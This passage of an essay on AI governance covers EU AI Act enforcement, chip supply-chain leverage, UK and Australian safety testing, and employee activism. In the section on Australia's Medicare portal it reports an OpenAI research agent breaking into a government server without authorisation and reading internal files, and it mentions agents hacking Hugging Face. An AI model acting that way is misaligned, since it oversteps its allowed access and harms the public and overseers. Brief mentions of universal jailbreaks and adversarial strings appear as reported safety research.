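Lost sales overstate the damage, because the company would also save the cost of serving those customers. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists who put the profit margin of an average AI company at 50% to 60%. At 50%, leaving would cost about $4.9 billion a year. A year outside the EU costs more than one maximum fine if the European share of sales multiplied by the margin on them is above 3%. A company with a 15% share passes that threshold at any margin above 20%, but one with a 5% share would need a margin above 60%, so leaving might start to look reasonable.

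A large developer probably won't abandon Europe over a fine, but it may decide to risk one. If it thinks there's a one in ten chance of the maximum fine, the expected cost is $195 million, and a safety measure that delays an important product could easily cost more. Holding a new model back from Europe for three months would cost at most a quarter of a year's European sales, about $2.4 billion, and usually far less, because customers could keep using the old model.

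The power to take a model off the market is a much bigger threat, since it could cost the company all its European sales of that model. But European hospitals, banks and programmers would lose the model too, and the more they depend on it, the more reluctant the Commission will be to give the order.

The Commission does punish large American companies under its other digital laws. In July 2026, for example, it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaking the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for big platforms. etailment reports that in September Google changed its search results so that they no longer favoured its other services. Both results required a law with clear prohibitions and a regulator with long experience of competition cases, and the AI Office doesn't have either yet.

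### The 2022 debate about working in Brussels

When the AI Act was still a draft, some people worried about advanced AI were deciding whether to build careers in Brussels. *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* collected their arguments in early 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking.

Supporters argued that the EU was making its decisions first, and that its legal definitions could shape industry practice for 15 to 30 years. Their timing was good, because the idea of general-purpose AI had just entered the draft and later became the basis of frontier developers' current duties. But the law has proved easier to change than supporters expected. The Omnibus amended it less than two years after it entered into force. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses, which Siegmann and Anderljung had thought especially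 likely to spread, but kept the duties for frontier models on schedule.

Supporters also thought the EU would be more careful than the United States or China. Its treaties include the precautionary principle, its consumers seemed to want trustworthy products, and because it lagged in AI, it had less to lose by slowing the leaders down. Later events don't fit this view well. *The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes a turn towards deregulation, encouraged by former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's weak competitiveness. The Commission dropped a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Falling behind seems to have made European governments at least as eager to catch up as to slow others down.

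The argument from neglectedness was that one more person could expect to make a difference, because only about five people from the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, were working full-time on EU AI governance. By November 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had earlier run a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, chaired the AI Act's scientific panel, which can warn the AI Office about dangerous models. The panel's vice-chair was Nicolas Moës, whom Siegmann and Anderljung had thanked for comments in 2022. These two careers show that specialists could reach influential positions within a few years, though they don't show what the average newcomer achieved.

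The main argument against this view was that the EU is not an AI superpower. Only 10 of 74 known AGI projects were in the EU, and none of them was among the best funded. The gap was still large in the figures Csernatoni cites from Draghi's report, in which the United States produced 73% of foundational AI models since 2017 and China 15%. This is a poor objection to the Brussels Effect itself, which depends on having customers rather than developers, but a better one if the important decisions concern models that nobody is selling.

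Sceptics also pointed out that the EU has no equivalent of the Pentagon or the National Security Agency, so it would have little influence if AGI came out of military research. The final Act strengthens their case because it excludes military and national security uses. The EU had no say when the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over how the American military could use Claude. Some sceptics also thought legislation would come too late to matter if AGI arrived within about five years.

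Finally, some feared that EU rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because American companies earn more in Europe. This matters most if AGI turns out to be easy to control, so that the main question is who gets it first, and if Chinese developers would use it worse than American ones. The concern also depends on safety rules slowing research. There's no public evidence that the AI Act delayed any training run, and better security before the Hugging Face attack might have saved OpenAI time. The imbalance is real, though. A Chinese company that publishes its weights in Europe falls under the Act, but a fine based on turnover is hard to collect if the company has few sales or assets there.

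### Can rules work without technology?

Some people who would once have relied on the Brussels Effect now doubt that it works for AI. *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (Mok, 2025) calls the effect passive because it depends on foreign companies wanting to enter the European market. The United States and China compete with subsidies and export controls, which the EU finds harder to agree on. Many countries also want AI models trained on their own languages and cultures, so they may be less willing to adopt EU rules. Critics in France and Germany complain that the AI Act burdens start-ups.

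Mok wants the EU to replace the Brussels effect with a "Brussels Agenda", under which it would keep its commitment to rights, put more effort into setting international standards, and defend a form of governance that includes companies, researchers and civil society alongside states. This may be sensible, but standards bodies can't recall a model. Mok also wrote before the Commission could enforce the duties on general-purpose models, so his evidence is mostly about the politics around the law rather than how companies responded to it.

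Csernatoni worries instead that the EU will lose its credibility as a rule-maker by weakening its own rules while remaining dependent on American technology. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70% of the European cloud market, and the largest European provider has 2%. She thinks scarce capital and a fragmented market hold back European AI more than regulation does, and she wants the EU to invest heavily while keeping its safeguards.

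Anthropic's suspension of two models under American export controls made it easier to imagine Washington using that dependence to put pressure on Europe. If Washington can interrupt access to the best models, European officials may hesitate to punish the companies that make them. Growing European dependence on these companies weakens the Brussels Effect, which works because the companies need European customers.

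*Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that attracted attention among European policymakers, takes this fear much further. As Sarah Weiler summarises it in her response, AI comes to dominate economic growth, and Europe becomes a vassal of whoever rents it the models. The scenario's main remedy is to build many more data centres in Europe, so that Europeans can run advanced AI on their own territory and under their own law.

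Weiler, a doctoral researcher who studies foreign policy, is also frustrated by European inaction but objects that the story's assumptions are hidden. The United States might keep its hold over Europe even if the data centres were European, because the leading developers would still be American. More data centres might also speed up AI development and so increase the risks. Access to the newest model might matter less than it does in the story if rivals can quickly copy its abilities, as Chinese developers seem to do. She also worries that governments would weaken environmental and labour standards to attract the investment.

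A reader commenting as pmanen saw a contradiction in the plan, because a data centre in Ireland that uses American chips and runs American models on an American company's cloud would tie Europe more closely to the United States. The reader also thought the scenario undervalued what Europe already has, including its market, ASML (the Dutch company whose machines advanced chipmakers depend on) and decent relations with both superpowers.

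One defender replied that a scenario is like a fire alarm and shouldn't also have to be a fire-safety report. The defender added that the scenario was deliberately limited to keeping Europe able to act, and that Europe can't do much about concentrated power or international coordination without power of its own. Weiler agreed that stories can prompt action but answered that the choice of means matters, because a building programme run with American companies could strengthen the firms Europe hopes to regulate and would take money and attention from other plans.

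The critics are right that a data centre's location doesn't determine who controls the model running there. European data centres would help most if European operators owned the chips and could switch to another model, such as Mistral's or an open-weight one, when an American company withdrew its own. The Commission could then order an unsafe model off the market without leaving hospitals and businesses with nothing to use. Whether they could switch depends on how good the alternative models are and on whether their contracts and software let them change provider. Such contracts and software would cost far less than a continent-wide building programme.

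## The view that smaller states can matter

Some people think that *middle powers*, states other than the United States and China with some influence over AI, get too little attention. A few of them host companies that the chip supply chain depends on and that nobody could replace quickly. The British government employs a large team of experts to test AI models. Neither South Korea nor Australia can offer AI companies a market as large as the EU's, but several middle powers could act together as a large market. Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 310 million people, more than two-thirds as many as the EU.

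### The chip supply chain

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is an unusually good point of control because AI chips are physical objects that few firms can make, while anyone can copy an algorithm. They point out that a handful of firms dominate several steps of the supply chain.

Lithography machines use light to print circuits onto silicon. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and a rival would probably need many years to catch up. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are easier to replace because Nikon in Japan also makes some of them. The Dutch government grants the export licences, but ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego, and American parts like this give the US government a legal claim over where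 the machines go.

The German company Zeiss makes the lenses and mirrors for ASML's machines, as UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China* notes. ASML has no other supplier of EUV mirrors, so Zeiss is about as hard to replace as ASML. But Germany would find it awkward to withhold the mirrors, because ASML is in the Netherlands and most goods move within the EU without an export licence.

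Photoresists are light-sensitive chemicals that coat the silicon before printing. Japanese companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo make most of the advanced ones, and chipmakers can't switch easily because they tune their production to a particular resist. Japan has used this position without American encouragement. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it began requiring individual licences to ship EUV photoresist and two other materials to South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept their factories running, partly by buying photoresist from a Japanese company's venture in Belgium, and their government paid to develop substitutes. By the time Japan lifted the controls in 2023, its customers had found ways to depend on it less.

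AI chips also need fast memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites a projection that South Korea would produce over 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025. The American company Micron is an alternative, but it would be years before it could take over both Korean firms' orders. South Korea's government could restrict exports, but the US or China could retaliate. More than half of South Korea's chip exports went to China in 2024, and both Korean firms have factories there that run on American equipment.

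The last step is fabrication, which Taiwan's TSMC dominates. Samsung and Intel have advanced factories too, but moving a chip design to another manufacturer can take more than a year. Taiwan's government has to approve TSMC's factories abroad, so it can slow the move of production to Arizona. The government is very unlikely to cut off American customers, because it relies on American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion.

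### How the Dutch came to restrict ASML

ASML's sales to China are the best evidence of how freely such a government can act. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines, which they could still buy. They have used these machines to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each silicon wafer several times, which costs more and creates more waste.

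In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring licences for the better DUV machines. That October, the United States restricted two older models on its own, on the grounds that they contained some American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled to get licences from two governments at once. In September 2024 the Netherlands regained the licensing of both models by adopting the American policy. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* describes this change and the new Dutch rules, which borrowed the American wording.

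The Match Act, one of the chip bills that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill in December 2026, would go further. It would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to adopt American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking machines in China. If they didn't, Washington would apply its own rules to their companies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill and insisted that controls must be voluntary, according to The Straits Times' *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*. His government formally rejected the bill in November.

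The Dutch also have a lot of money at stake. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that ASML earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in China in 2025. Its finance chief has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut total revenue by 14% to 15%, or about €4.7 billion at the 2025 level.

Control over servicing may also be the strongest form of influence left. Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, which weakens any ban on new sales. But without ASML's maintenance, their factories would produce fewer working chips within 12 to 18 months. Critics of the bill answer that Chinese engineers could take the machines apart and learn to copy them, which would reduce Dutch influence.

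Washington has largely decided whether to restrict exports, while the Dutch have had more say over when the restrictions came and how far they went. That influence still matters a great deal. Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and over 300 are now thought to be running in Chinese factories. Stricter Dutch rules a few years earlier could have prevented many of those sales. However, these restrictions all targeted China. No government has tried to use ASML to make American AI companies more careful, and the Dutch record gives little reason to expect that the Netherlands could do so against Washington's wishes.

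### What Britain gets for its expertise

Britain has no major AI developer of its own. Its main asset is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023 with £100 million for two years. Chatham House, a London think tank, points out that the biggest AI companies spend more than that in a week. But the money still made AISI the best-funded government body that regularly tests the most powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

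AISI gets models before their release under voluntary agreements with developers. No British law requires a company to hand over a model or wait for the test results. In practice, AISI's access also depends on the US government. News reports in September 2026 revealed that the White House had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In a letter that month, AISI wrote that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

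British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. On October 12, after weeks of talks with American officials and the companies, AI minister Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked about access, Narayan was confident that the testing would continue, but he said a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

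Companies do change their models because of government tests. Narayan has said that AISI works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before a model is widely used. In September 2025 Anthropic said that it had restructured part of its safeguards after British and American government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method for getting a model to answer almost any forbidden question. OpenAI described fixes it had made to its protections against biological misuse after similar tests.

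Other evidence suggests wider progress. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Developers had their own reasons to improve, so AISI was not responsible for all of this change. Repairing a safeguard also costs a company much less than holding back a profitable model for months, and AISI has no power to order a delay.

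The British government wants to amend a cybersecurity bill to add legal duties on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Officials would then learn more about what had already gone wrong, but the amendment wouldn't guarantee AISI access to the next model.

### Coalitions and swing states

A middle power that can't get much from an AI company on its own may get more by acting with other countries. Suppose an outside audit would cost a developer $200 million a year, mostly through delays, and the developer makes a profit of $50 million a year in Australia. It would rather leave Australia than agree to the audit. But if five countries where it makes a total profit of $600 million a year require the same audit, leaving would cost it three times as much as complying. This only works if one audit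 satisfies all five countries. Five separate audits at the same price would cost $1 billion a year, and the developer would have good reason to leave all five countries.

A coalition would have other things to trade, including sites and electricity for data centres, the services of its testers, and permission to train models on copyrighted work. In return it could ask for prompt incident reports or guaranteed access to new models. It could also threaten to slow its exports of chips or machines, but that threat would be hard to believe, because the coalition's own companies would lose sales and its citizens use the AI that runs on those chips.

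Tran focuses more on how middle powers could act as brokers. Tran argues that governments have to rely on audits, certificates and test reports because even developers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer, and they keep many details secret. These assessments are only as good as the institutions that produce them. The United States and China are unlikely to trust each other's inspectors, but both might trust a third country's. Tran calls the countries that could play this role *technological swing states*. They have considerable technical ability and ties to both superpowers, but they can't impose rules on others.

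Tran finds different strategies in three such states:

- South Korea delays and hedges. After the American chip controls of 2022, it won waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese factories with American equipment, which gave both firms time to rearrange their investments.
- Singapore works with different partners on different tasks. It hosts many of the region's data centres and undersea cables, and industry groups have used its 2019 framework for governing AI as a template.
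- India tries to change what the negotiations are about. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it moved the discussion of AI from security towards economic development.

These examples show that the three states are well connected, but not that they have changed how anyone builds frontier models. Tran doesn't claim to offer a full causal theory. Such gains can also be fragile. In the Korean case, the Trump administration signalled in mid-2025 that it might withdraw the waivers.

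Smaller states could still be useful as brokers. A country like Singapore could help define what counts as an incident for the new channel between the United States and China. Brokering inspections of models would be much harder. Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, so a broker would have to design tests that work without that access.

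Chatham House also doubts that middle powers want strict rules. They worry about being cut off from the best AI, which makes them less willing to regulate the companies that supply it. Each may then prefer a private deal with Washington to a common position against it. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, 62 countries signed a joint statement, but Britain joined the United States in refusing, according to the German research institute GIGA (2025).

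The coalition that has achieved the most so far is one that Washington wanted. GIGA lists the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Australia among the places that have joined the United States and the EU in restricting China's access to advanced chips or the machines that make them. Washington also leads "Pax Silica", a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains because of shared economic interests rather than values. Chatham House notes that some scholars, such as Anton Leicht, think such an alliance could eventually be stronger than one based on values.

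### Australia and the Medicare portal

An incident in June 2026 became an unplanned test of what Australia, a middle power, could get from a frontier developer. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked some of the safeguards in its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password, then read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the government later called the impact minor.

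The timeline below relies mainly on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19, Australian time (June 18 in the US) | The agent opens non-public files on the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
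| September 11 | Government security staff notice the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| September 17 | The responsible minister's office hears about it |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

The Australian government heard nothing about the breach for 12 weeks, though OpenAI had known about it for at least four of them. The news then took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, a delay that was Australia's own fault. A legal duty to report breaches would have shortened the first delay but not the second.

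Australia could demand very little. In late 2025 its government dropped a plan for mandatory AI guardrails and set up an AI Safety Institute that could only give advice, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to tell the government about such a breach. OpenAI also agreed that, without its email, Australia might never have discovered the breach.

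Criminal law didn't help much either. Australia bans unauthorised access to computers, but Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says it's unclear whether the breach broke any law. Police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

Still, the government obtained more than one would expect from its legal powers. Sam Altman declined to appear before a parliamentary inquiry in October, but OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice of any future breach and a review of the agents' testing back to November 2025. The company was already notifying governments faster. The week before the hearing, it told the New South Wales government about another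 hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

It's unclear how much of this was due to Australia. OpenAI was already reviewing its agents' behaviour because of the attack on Hugging Face, and it notified more than 100 organisations around the world. Keeping the promises was also easy compared with delaying a model. Both companies wanted an exemption from copyright law for training models, which Australia had refused, but there's no public evidence that it used this as leverage.

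In November the Australian government announced that it would create an AI regulator and introduce a law in 2027. Frontier developers operating there would have to report incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluations and maintain security controls at every stage of development. The security requirement could cover models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there is no draft law yet, and no threshold for which companies it would cover.

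OpenAI would probably obey such a law, since it wants to do business in Australia and has already said it would welcome a duty to report. A developer might be less willing to obey rules that cost it much more, because Australia has only about a sixteenth as many people as the EU. Australia could also do little to enforce the law against a foreign developer with no customers there, even though that developer's agents could break into the same portal.

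### Who depends on whom

All of these countries rely on the United States for cloud services, the best AI models and often military protection. The dispute over AISI's access makes this dependence hard to dismiss, because a White House request was apparently enough to keep new models from a close ally's testers. Australia and Japan have even more reason to avoid a quarrel, because they count on American forces to deter China. On this view, a middle power can influence AI only where Washington doesn't object.

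Defenders of middle powers reply that the United States depends on them too. American developers can't train larger models without chips from Taiwan, memory from South Korea and, indirectly, machines from the Netherlands. American export controls also work much better with allied help. Tran argues that too much American pressure on South Korea risks pushing it towards Beijing. The Match Act can support either side of this argument, because Congress's threat to the Dutch suggests both that their cooperation matters and that Congress doesn't think they could easily refuse.

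Each side depends on the other, but the United States can use its leverage faster. It can cut off access to a model within hours. If the Dutch company ASML stopped delivering new machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has, and even a halt to servicing would take months to do serious damage. Meanwhile, ASML would lose its best customers. A middle power therefore has more bargaining power when negotiating a rule over several years than in a sudden crisis.

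A smaller state's influence also depends a lot on what it asks for. Britain got its testers' access back within weeks, and Washington gave up very little by letting them in. The Dutch spent months lobbying against a bill that leaders of both American parties wanted, and by early December the bill was closer to becoming law than when they started.

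## The view that researchers, universities and employees matter

Companies and governments both rely on a fairly small group of people who understand how AI models work. These people invent the training methods that companies use and describe the dangers that legislatures later pass laws against. People who think researchers matter most would rather influence this group than any single company or government, because its ideas can reach all of them.

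They also argue that good AI researchers are scarce, so a company has to listen to the ones it employs. And the public may believe a scientist's warning when it wouldn't believe a company that profits from its models or a politician who wants votes.

Researchers can't compel anyone to act, though, so their influence depends on what companies and governments do with their work, and on who employs them. A professor can publish an embarrassing result about a company's model without asking permission but usually can't look inside the model, while an employee who can may lose her job for publishing what she finds.

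### How experts shape policy

The political scientist Peter Haas set out the standard theory of expert influence in 1992. He used the term *epistemic community* for a network of professionals with recognised expertise and a claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Haas thought such networks matter most when leaders are uncertain. A president who doesn't understand a new problem can't tell which policy would serve the country's interests, so he asks experts. Their description of the problem then narrows the options he considers. If experts in a rival country describe the problem in the same way, the two governments may come to have compatible goals.

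Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, used this theory to explain the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. From the late 1950s, a group of American scientists and strategists argued that defending cities against nuclear missiles would make both superpowers less safe, because each would build more missiles to get through the other's defences. Some of them advised presidents Kennedy and Johnson, and others put the argument to Soviet scientists at private meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected it when the American defence secretary put it to him in person in 1967. Five years later, in the treaty, the two countries agreed to defend no more than two sites each.

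The experts weren't the only cause. Missile defences were expensive and probably wouldn't have worked, and many Americans objected to having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. But the experts explained why a country might gain by giving up a defence, which few politicians would have worked out for themselves.

AI researchers have had some success with the first step, getting leaders to take a danger seriously. TIME reported that in May 2023 hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about policy could all sign it. By Haas's definition, an epistemic community also needs a shared policy goal, which AI researchers as a whole don't have.

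### What universities still contribute

The governance scholar Jade Leung predicted in 2019 that researchers would lose influence as AI developed, and by some measures universities already have. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared six leading American universities with five companies (Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic). It covered papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half the paper and half its citations.

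| Group | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Stanford alone | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Google DeepMind alone | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI alone | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |

The companies' lead depends on Google DeepMind. The other four companies have about 50,000 citations combined, well below the universities' total. The sample leaves out every university outside the United States, so it can't measure academia as a whole. But it also undercounts the companies, because it omits papers found only on Meta's website and an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations.

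Citations are a rough measure of influence. People who use a popular model tend to cite the paper that announced it, whether or not it contains a new idea. Strauss and colleagues note that universities often supply the basic concepts that companies later refine. Researchers also cannot cite work that a company keeps secret. Google DeepMind's published output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping results from its rivals.

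Universities have fallen furthest behind in training large models. By Stanford's count, companies working alone now produce nearly all notable models. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) already attributed almost all of the most compute-intensive training to industry. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions and found that only about one in ten had access to H100 chips. By the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s.

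University researchers can still discover techniques that don't require much compute. In 2023 researchers at Stanford published direct preference optimisation, a simpler way to train a model on which of two answers people prefer. They tested it on models with no more than 6 billion parameters, and Meta used it the following year for its far larger Llama 3 models. Counts by employer can also understate academic work. Cottier and colleagues found that the largest language models used more innovations from Google than from any other company. One of their examples is layer normalisation, a method for keeping training stable. Two of the three researchers who introduced it were at the University of Toronto, and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked for both Toronto and Google.

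Universities have an advantage in testing and criticising what companies claim because they don't have to protect the product. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points out that Amodei has admitted that Anthropic's long safety reports contain only what the company chooses to include. In 2023 a team led from Carnegie Mellon found strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer questions they would normally refuse. The researchers developed the strings on open-weight models and then showed, without any help from OpenAI, that many of them also worked on ChatGPT.

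Academics also study harms that companies neglect. Strauss and colleagues found 53 university papers on misinformation and only 8 from companies, a much wider gap than in generative AI research overall. But academics can usually show only that a chatbot can mislead people, because the company holds the records needed to measure how often it does. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics samples of these records and accredited auditors deeper access, with legal protection for companies that share them.

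Universities have probably lost the least influence in their role as advisers to governments. After the first global AI summit, in 2023, governments asked Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, to lead an international report on AI safety, and 96 experts contributed to its first full edition in January 2025. Countries with very different policies could support the report because it reviews the evidence and doesn't recommend laws. This also limits what it can change. Academic advisers may become less independent, because universities can come to depend on the companies that control access to the best models and advanced compute, as the policy researchers Sharma and Monalisa warn. A professor who needs a company's permission for her next study may be reluctant to criticise it.

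### Employees as a separate group

University researchers mostly influence a company from outside, but employees can refuse to do the work. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments have little incentive to restrain companies that add to national power, so pressure from inside the companies has to supplement regulation. According to Haydn Belfield, whom Reis cites, earlier campaigns succeeded because AI workers share a fairly coherent culture and companies compete for a limited supply of them.

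Several of those campaigns took place in 2018.

| Employer | What staff opposed | Signatures | What management did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone video | Over 3,000 | Left the project |
| Google | A censored search engine for China | Over 1,000 | Ended the project |
| Microsoft | A bid for a Pentagon cloud contract | Not known | Continued |
| Amazon | Selling facial recognition to police | Hundreds | Continued |
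| Amazon | AI for oil extraction | About 6,000 | Continued |

The number of signatures doesn't explain the results, since the letter with the most signatures failed. The money each company stood to lose by agreeing probably mattered more. Microsoft was competing for a contract worth up to $10 billion, far more than Google was likely to earn from Maven. Even Google's staff won less than it first seemed, because the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

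Employees can also tell the public what they know, if their contracts allow it. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that their letter gave few details. California's frontier AI law now protects employees who report serious dangers.

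### The Pacing the Frontier letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signature list saved that day in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Of the signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. By August 4, the statement had more than 1,300 signatures.

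The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had spoken to many of the signatories and told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, rather than an immediate pause (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

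Company leaders signed the letter too, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss the letter as a complaint from junior staff, but they also suggest that it asked little of the companies. Even so, the signatories disagreed about what it proposed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis. John Schulman, of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in.

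OpenAI endorsed the idea and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It also paused some of its training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach, so there's little reason to credit the letter.

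The letter had a clearer, though small, effect on politicians. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, issued a statement of support, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), in which he called for mandatory rules and cited both the warnings from AI workers and the hacking incidents. The White House did not adopt the request.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

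One of the signatories was Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On September 8 he resigned and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but felt it had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that his posts had 169 million views within five days, 28 times as many as an earlier high-profile resignation from OpenAI received.

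Coxon gave up money to say this, which made him easier to believe. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees had to stay for six to receive any of their shares. He was worried about what the company would do as competitive pressure grew, but said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

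Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Isaac and Conger report in *Doomsday conversations snowball at AI firms as workers urge caution* that some AI workers urged top executives to pause development. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals.

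Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down and promising to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. The essay gives reasons other than the resignation and doesn't mention Coxon, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out. Amodei also said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but neither that nor the timing shows that Coxon pressured him into acting.

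Amodei's earlier writing supports his account. He called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Kahn (2026) discusses in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. By June Amodei thought new models such as Claude Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable, and in July he signed the letter. Altman likewise said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people paid attention, but probably had much less effect on what Amodei proposed.

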